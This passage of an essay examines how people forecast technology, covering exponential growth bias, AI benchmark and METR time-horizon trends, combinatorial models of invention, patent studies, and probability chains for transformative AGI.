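People make a similar mistake when they read AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that when progress is steady on a log scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. On an ordinary chart, the first rise looks like a gain of two points, so a reader might expect a model at 10% to reach 12% next.

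Todd gives this as one reason his forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

The doubling rule fails at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. One alternative is to double the odds, which are the share of answers that are right divided by the share that are wrong. This nearly doubles a low score and nearly halves the errors at a high one, so a rise from 90% to 95% is about as big a step as one from 2% to 4%. The table starts at 2% and compares repeated doubling of the odds with a forecast that adds two points each time.

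| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |
| Two points added | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The odds row is an S-curve, and its slow start misleads people. Scores on real benchmarks don't have to follow this curve. They would stall on a test with many easy questions and a few extremely hard ones, and errors in a test's answer key may cap scores below 100%.

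### Judging AI by what it can already do

People can also lean on the present without extending any numbers, by assuming that a technology will go on doing the kinds of task it does now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that this leads forecasters to underestimate AI badly. The argument has four premises:

1. AI has repeatedly learned to do tasks unlike those it could do before.
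2. Where AI scores close to zero, forecasters have no useful trend to extend.
3. Most of the economic gains from AI will come from tasks it can't yet do.
4. For those tasks, forecasters do better to reason from how hard the task is, using the human brain as a guide to the computing and data required.

**New kinds of task.** Erdil cites economists who generalised from the AI of their day. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on whether programmers could specify rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, soon made that wrong. Others then described AI as "prediction machines", shortly before systems that generate text and images came to dominate the field. In 2016 the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that had no entries for programming, mathematics or image generation.

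These failures are hand-picked, so they can't show how often such reasoning fails. But the abilities missing from Ng's table are hard to dismiss, because they include much of what people now use AI for. Todd notes another case, from after Erdil wrote. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Todd had doubted that success on hard problems with known answers would carry over so soon to new ones. Still, AI was already improving quickly at maths, so this supports Erdil less than a sudden success would in a field where AI had made no progress.

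A score of zero is poor evidence that a task is far off, and equally poor evidence that it is close. If a model fails all 100 tasks in a test, its true success rate could be anything from zero to about 3%. If that rate doubles every year, it would take about four years to reach 50% from 3%, but about fourteen from 0.003%. The test result is consistent with either. Test designers can get more information by adding easier versions of the same task.

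Erdil criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages, and about 23% of that would be worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%, raising productivity by about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%.

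Erdil accepts this estimate as reasonable for somewhat better versions of existing language models, but objects that AI will be able to do far more within ten years. New abilities alone don't change the result much, though. If AI could affect 60% of work instead of 20%, the same calculation would give 2.4%. For a very large effect, most of those tasks would also have to be worth automating, with bigger savings on each. That could well happen as AI gets cheaper, particularly since the 23% came from a study of computer vision, but it is a separate assumption. Firms would also have to adopt the systems, which takes time.

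**Reasoning from the brain.** Erdil's main historical example is Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer chips and predicted human-level AI for 2029. That date is three years away, so the forecast can't yet count as a success. Erdil contrasts Kurzweil's forecast with a 2012 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away.

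Erdil's own calculation starts from the fact that the brain exists, so some learning method must be able to match it with a known amount of computing. Developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a good enough method. Erdil assumes that the total computing needed to find one lies between what people have already used, which is 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives developers about a 16–20% chance of finding the method by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

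The result depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^35, the same method would give 33–60% before any discount. A calculation like this can show that human-level AI by 2030 is not absurd, but it isn't much use for predicting a date.

Erdil agrees that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. That fits Mullins's finding that trend-based forecasts succeeded far more often than expert judgement. The case against extrapolation is strongest for tasks with no trend to extrapolate, where forecasters can usually justify only a very wide range.

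### The pandemic comparison

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo, made both criticisms of leaning on the present in a September 2025 essay. Many commentators were then saying that AI progress had stalled and that the industry was a bubble. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Schrittwieser compared them to the politicians and journalists of early 2020, who were slow to take the coming pandemic seriously even after the growth in cases had made its scale obvious. As evidence, he cited several sets of tests on which AI was still improving exponentially.

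Schrittwieser has a professional interest in AI's success, but was right that progress had not stalled. The comparison with Covid is less helpful for longer-term forecasts. Early 2020 showed why a doubling time should be taken seriously for the next few months, but epidemics are also the standard example of exponential growth that flattens into an S-curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes. We can't infer from Covid how long AI's doubling will last. An epidemic also spreads simply because each infected person infects others, while progress in AI depends on continued investment and research.

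### Do experts make the same mistake?

The laboratory results don't transfer easily to professional technology forecasters. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to avoid formal mathematics and gave them 30 seconds per problem. A professional can use a spreadsheet and plot the data on a log scale. In some of Hutzler and colleagues' tests, using a log scale removed most of the error.

People in the experiments were also given the growth rate, or told to assume that nothing would interrupt the trend. Outside the laboratory, trends do get interrupted, and someone who guesses low may be sensibly allowing for that.

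Some evidence suggests, however, that education and tools may not prevent people from misjudging exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff's participants could use any tool, and their accuracy was unrelated to their level of education. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* reports that calculators can fix arithmetic errors but not a misunderstanding of how growth works, and that people strongly overestimate their own accuracy. Experts who don't think to check their guesses won't benefit from having the tools. None of this evidence shows how large the error is among specialists working with their own data.

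Old technology forecasts are evidence against a strong exponential growth bias among experts. With such a bias, experts would usually have predicted dates that were too late, but Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were too early about as often as too late. One possible reason is that most of those forecasts gave a date for an event, and people in the experiments did much better when asked "how long until?" than when asked "how much by then?" Many AI forecasts predict what score a system will reach by a given date, which is the harder task. If the laboratory results carry over, those forecasts should underestimate progress more often than forecasts of when AI will reach a given score. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

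People can also mistake other errors for exponential growth bias. The Foundation for American Innovation post describes University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued in early 2026 that the growth in AI's time horizon was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day, and the post calls this "exponential blindness". But the researchers had accounted for compounding, and their mistake was to expect the growth rate to fall. Doubt about the growth rate also contributed to Todd's low forecasts, alongside the misread scores. In early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends.

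Asking forecasters for both the growth rate they expect and the final figure would show whether they misjudged the rate or failed to compound it.

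## Why combinations are hard to foresee

Many new technologies combine several older ones. Forecasting them is a different problem from projecting a single quantity, such as a growth rate or a benchmark score, because even a short list of parts can be combined in an enormous number of ways.

### Inventions from existing parts

William Ogburn, who later directed the 1937 report on inventions, described in *Social Change* (1922) how inventors combine existing elements. A society with more of these elements therefore has more to invent with. Nobody could have built a streetcar with the materials and skills of the last ice age. Godin explains in *Innovation Without the Word* (2010) that Ogburn compared the growth of inventions to compound interest, because each new invention leads to more.

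The comparison to compound interest describes exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, although Ogburn often wrote of an accelerating rate. He thought growth would come in jumps rather than follow a smooth curve, because steam power led to a great many other inventions and the turbine to far fewer.

Ogburn also had some evidence that inventors can see a combination once its parts are available. He and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. If several people reach the same idea at about the same time, specialists could probably have foreseen it. But the list left out everything with a single inventor, so we can't tell from it how often several people reach the same idea. Some entries also cover discoveries made far apart in time, such as the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel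 published in the 1860s and others rediscovered in 1900.

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a general theory in *The Nature of Technology* (2009), where he wrote that "to invent something is to find it in what previously exists". In his account, every technology is made of other technologies and can become part of new ones. The polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, depended on fine control of heating and cooling and on methods for isolating short pieces of DNA. A forecaster could have known about both without foreseeing that they could be combined to copy DNA.

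### How quickly the combinations multiply

Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If a combination can have any number of parts, each part is either in or out, which gives 2^*n* possible sets. (That total includes the empty set and *n* sets with only one part.)

| Parts | Possible pairs | Possible sets of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
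| 11 | 55 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |
| 266 | 35,245 | about 10^80 |

Adding an eleventh part to ten creates only ten new pairs but doubles the number of possible combinations. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

These counts exaggerate the difficulty, because nearly all combinations are worthless, like the essay's example of chicken ice cream, and no sensible forecaster would consider them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré said that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind while he worked. The hard part is telling which plausible combinations will work and sell, and the counts don't measure how well people do that.

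### From too few ideas to too little capacity

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on these numbers in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his theory, researchers pair existing ideas and test the results, and the pairs that work become ideas for further pairs. The psychohistory essay illustrates this with an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. The table shows seven rounds of this example, with results rounded down each time.

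| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New useful ideas | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | about 1.6 million | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | about 153 million | about 1.5 million | about 8,700% |

This is acceleration in the strict sense, since the growth rate itself rises. It would be very easy to miss, because someone who watched the first three rounds would have seen average growth of about 47% per round and no clear trend in the rate. Projecting that rate for four more rounds gives about 1,460 ideas, but the process produces about 1.5 million.

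Testing costs money, though, and Weitzman's main point was that this cost eventually becomes the limit. Suppose each test costs $1 million. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, enough for 21 million tests if the country did nothing else. Round 6 would take about 7% of that, and round 7 more than seven times the whole economy. From then on, researchers always have more ideas than they can afford to test, so extra ideas make no difference. In the long run, the number of useful ideas can grow only as fast as the budget for testing them, and growth settles to a steady percentage.

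That result depends on the useful share staying at 1%. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if combinations get harder to develop, or become infinite if they get easier.

The economist Charles Jones (2023) offers a different explanation for steady growth. In his model, combinations vary in quality, and a new one matters only if it beats the best so far. In the psychohistory essay's example, quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Beating a score of 0 takes two tries on average, beating 1 takes about six, and beating 5 takes more than 3 million. Finding a better combination gets harder very quickly, but the number of combinations also grows very quickly, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

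Both models fit the past century, when American income per person grew at a fairly constant rate, but they imply different outcomes if AI makes searching easier. Economists can't yet say which model is more accurate, so even someone who accepted that all invention is combination would not know whether to expect acceleration.

### A long quiet phase before take-off

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used combinations to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their model people tinker with the goods they have, and now and then they improve one or join a few into something new, as the first aeroplane builders joined gliders and petrol engines. If *M* is the number of kinds of goods, the number added in each period is

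*P* × [*α*₁*C*(*M*, 1) + *α*₂*C*(*M*, 2) + *α*₃*C*(*M*, 3) + *α*₄*C*(*M*, 4)]

Here *C*(*M*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods from *M*. *P* sets how often tinkering succeeds overall, and the *α* values make larger combinations less likely to work. Koppl and colleagues set *P* at about 0.0006 and *α*ᵢ at 1/(6*i*)², and ignored combinations of more than four goods.

With 50 kinds of goods, these values give about 0.28 new kinds per period, or one every three or four periods. About 85% of those come from four-way combinations, because there are 230,300 ways to choose four goods from 50. With 100 kinds the rate is 4.4 per period, and with 200 it is about 70. Growing from 50 to 100 kinds therefore takes more than 50 periods, while growing from 100 to 200 takes about eight, even though people have not become better at tinkering.

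Koppl and colleagues conclude that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere, but that its place and date were largely accidental. The model can reproduce world output from AD 1 to 2015, but this is weak support because they chose the values to fit the curve and put in the actual population figures, which take off at about the same time as output. Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Stuart Kauffman studied a version of the model that includes chance in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019). They accept that rapid population growth is a simpler explanation for the shape of the curve.

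If the model is right, extending a trend is an unreliable way to forecast. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, examined several forms of the model and found that the curve gives no sign of the take-off until it begins. In one form, ordinary improvements produce steady exponential growth for about 200 steps, and then combinations take over almost at once. Their own formula dates that take-off almost exactly, so their claim that the timing is "essentially impossible to predict in advance" is too strong as a general statement. But a forecaster would need to know the values in the equation, and nobody has measured those for real technology.

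People have also forecast explosive growth that never came. Koppl and colleagues cite a 1960 calculation, published in *Science*, that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth started to slow within about a decade, and the date has now passed.

### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measured how much invention is recombination, using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new in each patent with one or more codes from a list of about 161,000. Overall, 77% of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent ones.

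About 60% of patents introduced a set of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% reused an existing set, usually to refine something. That ratio hardly changed in two centuries, but entirely new codes became much rarer after about 1870. This slowdown lasted 140 years, so it can't be due to any delay by examiners in creating codes for very recent technologies.

Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found an even stronger pattern in anti-allergy drugs, where chemists can identify the building blocks exactly. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined known chemical groups in new ways, and only 13% introduced a new group.

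So Ogburn and Arthur were largely right about where inventions come from. But the patent records don't fit the explosive models, in which new combinations arrive faster and faster as the stock of parts grows. The number of new combinations grew in step with the number of patents, while the number of possible combinations grew far more quickly. Inventors have been trying a shrinking share of the possible combinations, as Weitzman would expect once capacity is the limit. Patent records can't show whether there was an explosion before 1790.

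Inventors' searches are also far from random, which should help forecasters. Youn and colleagues estimate that if inventors picked combinations at random, the chance of picking the same one twice would be about 1 in 10,000. In about half of recent patents with several technology codes, all the codes belong to the same broad class.

### Predicting which technologies will meet

Tacchella, Napoletano and Pietronero (2020), in *The Language of Innovation*, tested whether software could predict new pairings of patent codes. They treated each patent as a sentence and its codes as words, and trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a patent's codes from one of them. The network gives each code a position in an abstract space, and codes that appear alongside similar codes end up close together. They then predicted that, of the pairs that had never appeared in the same patent, the closest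 would be the next to do so.

A pairing counted as a success only if later patents used it significantly more often than chance would explain. One example joined the patent codes for vehicle equipment and speed control, in patents for cars that detect and avoid obstacles. The two codes had been drawing closer for years before anyone combined them.

When Tacchella and colleagues compared a pair of codes that went on to succeed with one that did not, their program gave the successful pair the higher score about 85–87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But successful pairs are so rare that a list of the program's best candidates would still be mostly wrong. In one test, about 20,000 of some 8 million pairs succeeded. The program scored 0.104 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, which means that a list of 20,000 predictions would contain roughly 2,000 correct ones, about 40 times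 as many as picking at random. A much simpler method, based on how many neighbours two codes share, scored 0.077.

In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Tacchella, did better by having a language model read the patents as well. They used patents from 2019 to 2023 to predict which codes would first appear together in 2024. A pair that did so scored higher than one that did not 94% of the time. The model had seen no patents from 2024, so this comes close to a real forecast. They also found that codes that first appeared together in 2023 had, on average, been unusually similar as early as 2006.

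Even with a score of 94%, finding the successful pairs would take a great deal of work. The classification has about 7,200 codes, which make nearly 26 million pairs. A person considering one pair a minute without sleeping would need 49 years to get through them. If 6% of the unsuccessful pairs score higher than a typical successful one, there are probably more than a million false leads. The average similarity in 2006 also doesn't mean that anyone could have picked out the right pairs then.

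The programs are good at identifying which fields are moving towards each other, but they can't describe the resulting product. Fenoaltea and colleagues also point out that they looked only at pairs of technologies, while many inventions combine three or more.

### Required parts and alternative routes

Combinations can make a forecast too early if the goal needs every one of several parts, or too late if it needs only one of several routes.

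Suppose a product needs five parts, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready by a certain date. The chance that all five are ready by then is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A forecaster who assumes the product is likely because each part is likely will tend to expect it too early.

Suppose engineers could reach a goal by any of five routes, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the goal has about a 67% chance of success. A forecaster who looks at the routes one at a time and finds each unlikely will tend to predict that the goal will be reached later than it is.

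The errors in dates can be large. If each part or route has the same chance of arriving every year, the median wait for each might be ten years. The median wait would then be about 30 years for a product that needs five parts, and two years for a goal that any one of five routes can reach. A ten-year forecast would be about 20 years too early for the product and eight years too late for the goal. This may partly explain why Fye et al. and Mullins found errors in both directions, though neither study separated forecasts that needed several parts from those that had several routes.

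In practice, the chances are rarely independent. If the five parts all depend on the same breakthrough in batteries, the chance of getting them all could be close to 80%. If the five routes all need the same material that isn't available yet, the chance that any works could be close to 20%. Most projects also mix the two cases, because they need several parts and there is more than one way to make each. If each of the five parts can be made in two independent ways, and each way is 80% likely to work, the product's chance of success rises from 33% to 82%.

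### Gwern's many routes

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Technology Forecasting* that pessimists often take one design, find a step that looks too hard, and wrongly conclude that the technology won't happen. But a goal fails only if every route to it fails. A critic in 1900 could have shown correctly that no machine would fly like a bird, and still have been wrong to conclude that people would never fly. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at the same time, and needed only one to work.

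Gwern accepts that multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is sometimes valid, for instance when a law of physics rules something out or when every design runs into the same bottleneck. He compares two ways to produce a highly optimised human genome. Repeated embryo selection requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, which probably has only one practical method. Chemists can build a genome from scratch in many ways, so he expects synthesis to succeed first even though it started further behind.

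The argument's weakness is that it helps much more with predicting whether a technology will arrive than when. Most of the forecasts people argue about would be useless if they were off by 20 years, an error Gwern calls minor "in the grand scheme of things". His examples are also mainly successes. Physicists have tried several routes to fusion power since the 1950s, including magnetic fields and lasers, but after seventy years there was still no commercial power station. All the routes require controlling extremely hot matter, so they are far from independent.

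Pursuing several routes at once costs money. The Manhattan Project could afford it, but most projects can't. If Weitzman is right that the main limit is the capacity to develop ideas, many promising routes will go untried for a long time.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach. They defined transformative AGI as artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that people have deployed on a large scale. They listed ten events that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these chances together. The right-hand column shows the result of halving each event's chance of not happening, so that a 60% chance of happening becomes 80%.

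| Step | Their estimate | With half the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 80% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
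| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

Moderate changes to each step's probability make the total 30 times higher, so the 0.4% estimate is much less certain than it looks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, and they cite Gwern's essay. They answered that their steps were general enough to cover different routes and relied on only one specific technology, the silicon chip.

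That is a fair defence of some steps. Their definition does require robots, for example, because much valuable work is physical. The defence is less convincing for the derailments, which together reduce the probability by more than 60%. A war that delays AI by three years would push AGI past 2043 if it were otherwise due in 2041, but not if it were due in 2030. So if the technical steps go quickly, the later steps become more likely too, and a list of yes-or-no questions about 2043 can't easily account for that. AI might also help design the chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this for chips but doubted that it would speed up progress much.

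Since 2023 the step on algorithms has become more likely. AI's time horizon has kept doubling, and in September 2026 OpenAI published the AI-generated Millennium Prize solution that Todd mentions. But even if we treat the first two steps as certain, the combined probability rises only to 1.7%. Someone who accepts the other eight numbers can therefore see AI excel at mathematics and still think transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

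The third step, cost, matters most, and it is still hard to grade. Running a model of any given ability has become much cheaper since 2023, but this step concerns the cost of a system that doesn't exist yet. We can also infer little about robots from success in mathematics.

None of the five derailments had stopped AI development by December 2026. This is only slightly encouraging, because three and a half years without one were likely anyway. If the risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding one until 2043 has risen from 70% to about 75%.

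### The smartphone, foreseen before the transistor

Most of the argument that combinations are hard to foresee is theoretical. Weitzman, Jones, and Koppl and colleagues built models but graded no forecasts, while Youn and Teng measured what inventors had already done. Tacchella's and Fenoaltea's groups scored predictions made by software. Wise graded human forecasts, but of effects rather than combinations. Nobody seems to have compared how well people forecast parts with how well they forecast combinations in the same period.

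Many people described parts of the smartphone before it existed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that integrated circuits would lead to home computers and personal portable communications equipment. Asimov had forecast telephone screens for reading documents in 1964. Jones notes that the smartphone could not have come before electricity, radio and semiconductors.

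Several people also described something close to a complete smartphone. The inventor Nikola Tesla told *Collier's* magazine in 1926 that people would see and hear one another at any distance, using a device that fitted in a waistcoat pocket. In 1953 Mark Sullivan, the head of an American telephone company, predicted a phone that people would carry like a watch, with pictures and perhaps automatic translation. Pohl's joymaker of 1965–66 was closer still, apart from its ability to serve drinks. IBM began selling a phone with a touchscreen, calendar and email in 1994, and Apple released the iPhone in 2007.

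This sample is small and biased. We remember these forecasts because the smartphone arrived, and have forgotten most of the predicted gadgets that never did. But the order of events fits poorly with the popular belief. Tesla described the combination two decades before anyone built a working transistor, which the smartphone turned out to need and which science fiction writers failed to foresee.

Tesla was probably right because he described what the device would do and left open how it would work. Any technology that made radios small enough would have fulfilled his prediction. Someone predicting the transistor would have had to pick one particular method. People who say that inventions are easier to predict than combinations often think of an invention only by its function, such as a carriage without a horse, but of a combination in full detail. A fair comparison would describe both in the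 same way.

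## Forecasting a rate of progress that itself changes

Some forecasters have claimed that progress as a whole keeps getting faster. This is a bolder claim than saying that a trend will keep growing by a constant percentage.

### Heinlein's curve and Kurzweil's law

In "Where To?", his 1952 article about the world in 2000, Heinlein drew a curve of human achievement that rose more and more steeply. According to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, the graph had no numbers, so it doesn't show how much faster he expected progress to become.

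We can still compare the curve with the forecasts he made alongside it, since faster progress should have made them come true on time or early. Most of the things he thought probable had not happened by 2000, including homes on the moon, trips around the solar system for everyone, personal flying vehicles and a cure for cancer. Interplanetary travel looked promising when astronauts landed on the moon only 17 years after the article, but the last of them left in 1972 and nobody has visited another planet. He came closest with a personal telephone small enough to carry in a handbag. He was almost entirely right about what would not exist by 2000, but much of that list was easy, since it included time travel and faster-than-light travel.

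Heinlein also chose a convenient starting date. According to Observational Epidemiology's *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018), 1900 came at the end of a great burst of invention, and starting the chart a couple of decades earlier would have spoiled the curve. The telephone, practical electric lighting, the petrol car and radio all date from the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Steady acceleration from decade to decade is also hard to find between 1900 and 1940. After the war, several technologies happened to be on the steep part of their S-curves at once, so it was natural to think everything was speeding up.

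In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic roughly works. If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, a century contains about 15,000 years' worth of progress, and applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives about 20,000. But progress in general has no unit of measurement, so we can't check the estimate.

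Most of Kurzweil's law doesn't require progress to be faster than exponential. If the yearly gain doubles every ten years, the running total soon doubles every ten years too, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil did claim faster-than-exponential growth for computing, where he thought the time needed to double the computing power a dollar buys had fallen from three years in the early 20th century to one year by 2000. Two studies cited in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) give this claim some support, since they found that computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But since the mid-2000s the doubling time has generally been two years or longer.

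### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested a more modest forecast, that each technology's cost will keep falling at its recent rate. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors and beer. At the average rates in their data, the cost of a transistor halved about every 17 months and the cost of milk roughly every 35 years. Rates differ so much that a single curve for all progress would be of little use to a forecaster, even if it were accurate.

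Their model is called a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the drift (negative when the cost is falling) and *n*ₜ is the shock. Each year starts where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. Earlier researchers usually drew a straight line through the logarithms and treated any departure from it as temporary. In the random walk, a technology that falls behind its old trend has no tendency to catch up.

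The forecast simply continues the average change of the last *m* years. After *τ* years, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The *τ* term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet, and the *τ*²/*m* term from misjudging the drift. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the data look back, a misjudged growth rate does more damage than future shocks.

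Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. For a cost that falls by about 10% a year, the relationship in the data gives typical shocks of about 10%. The table applies the formula to such a cost, starting at 100, for a forecaster with 30 years of data. The true cost should fall within each range about two times in three.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 82–100 |
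| 5 | 61 | 48–77 |
| 10 | 37 | 26–53 |
| 20 | 14 | 8–24 |

A forecaster with only five years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about two after ten years, compared with 1.4 in the table. The ranges also widen if one year's shock carries over into the next, as it often did in the data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. Starting from every year they could, they made forecasts up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared all 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Once they allowed for the carry-over between years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts.

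At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, which counts against the idea that forecasters who extend past trends generally underestimate progress. The result is more convincing because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved. One was nuclear power, which got more expensive. A trend-follower who expected it to get cheaper would have been far too optimistic. The experts were too, and for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were about a third of the actual costs.

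The result is less informative about AI because more than half of the 53 technologies are chemicals, many with less than 20 years of data, and because it concerns falling costs rather than growing capabilities.

### METR's time horizon

AI progress is hard to measure over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got around this by measuring every task by how long it takes a person.

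Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the method before disputing METR's conclusions. The original version used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from chores that take a few seconds to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, ran each AI model on them, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

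chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = e^*x*/(1 + e^*x*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, regardless of how quickly the model works. The model's time horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If *β* is 1, the chance reaches 80% only when *t* is down to a quarter of *h*.

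*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizons in the table below. The last column shows the implied doubling time since the previous row.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
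| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Growth has sped up over the longer run. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, estimates a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) but 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold). The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the tasks, though. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days (4.6-fold).

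Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found strong evidence of acceleration, in three of the four measures it examined. It fitted several curves to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

Recent estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set and few tasks were left to test its limits. The long-run trend is less uncertain, with a doubling time since GPT-4 of 5.6 months using the low end of the range and 3.5 months using the high end. But a sudden speed-up within the last few months would be almost impossible to detect.

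The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with others, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

These are good reasons not to take a 12-hour horizon literally, but they are weaker objections to the trend. If every horizon were ten times too long, the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the gap between tests and real work were changing, and Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using AI companies' internal data, that the gap is widening.

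### Has the curve already bent?

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues, the University of Pennsylvania researchers whose forecast was overtaken by new models the same day, argued that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. Their curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon should grow by less each month.

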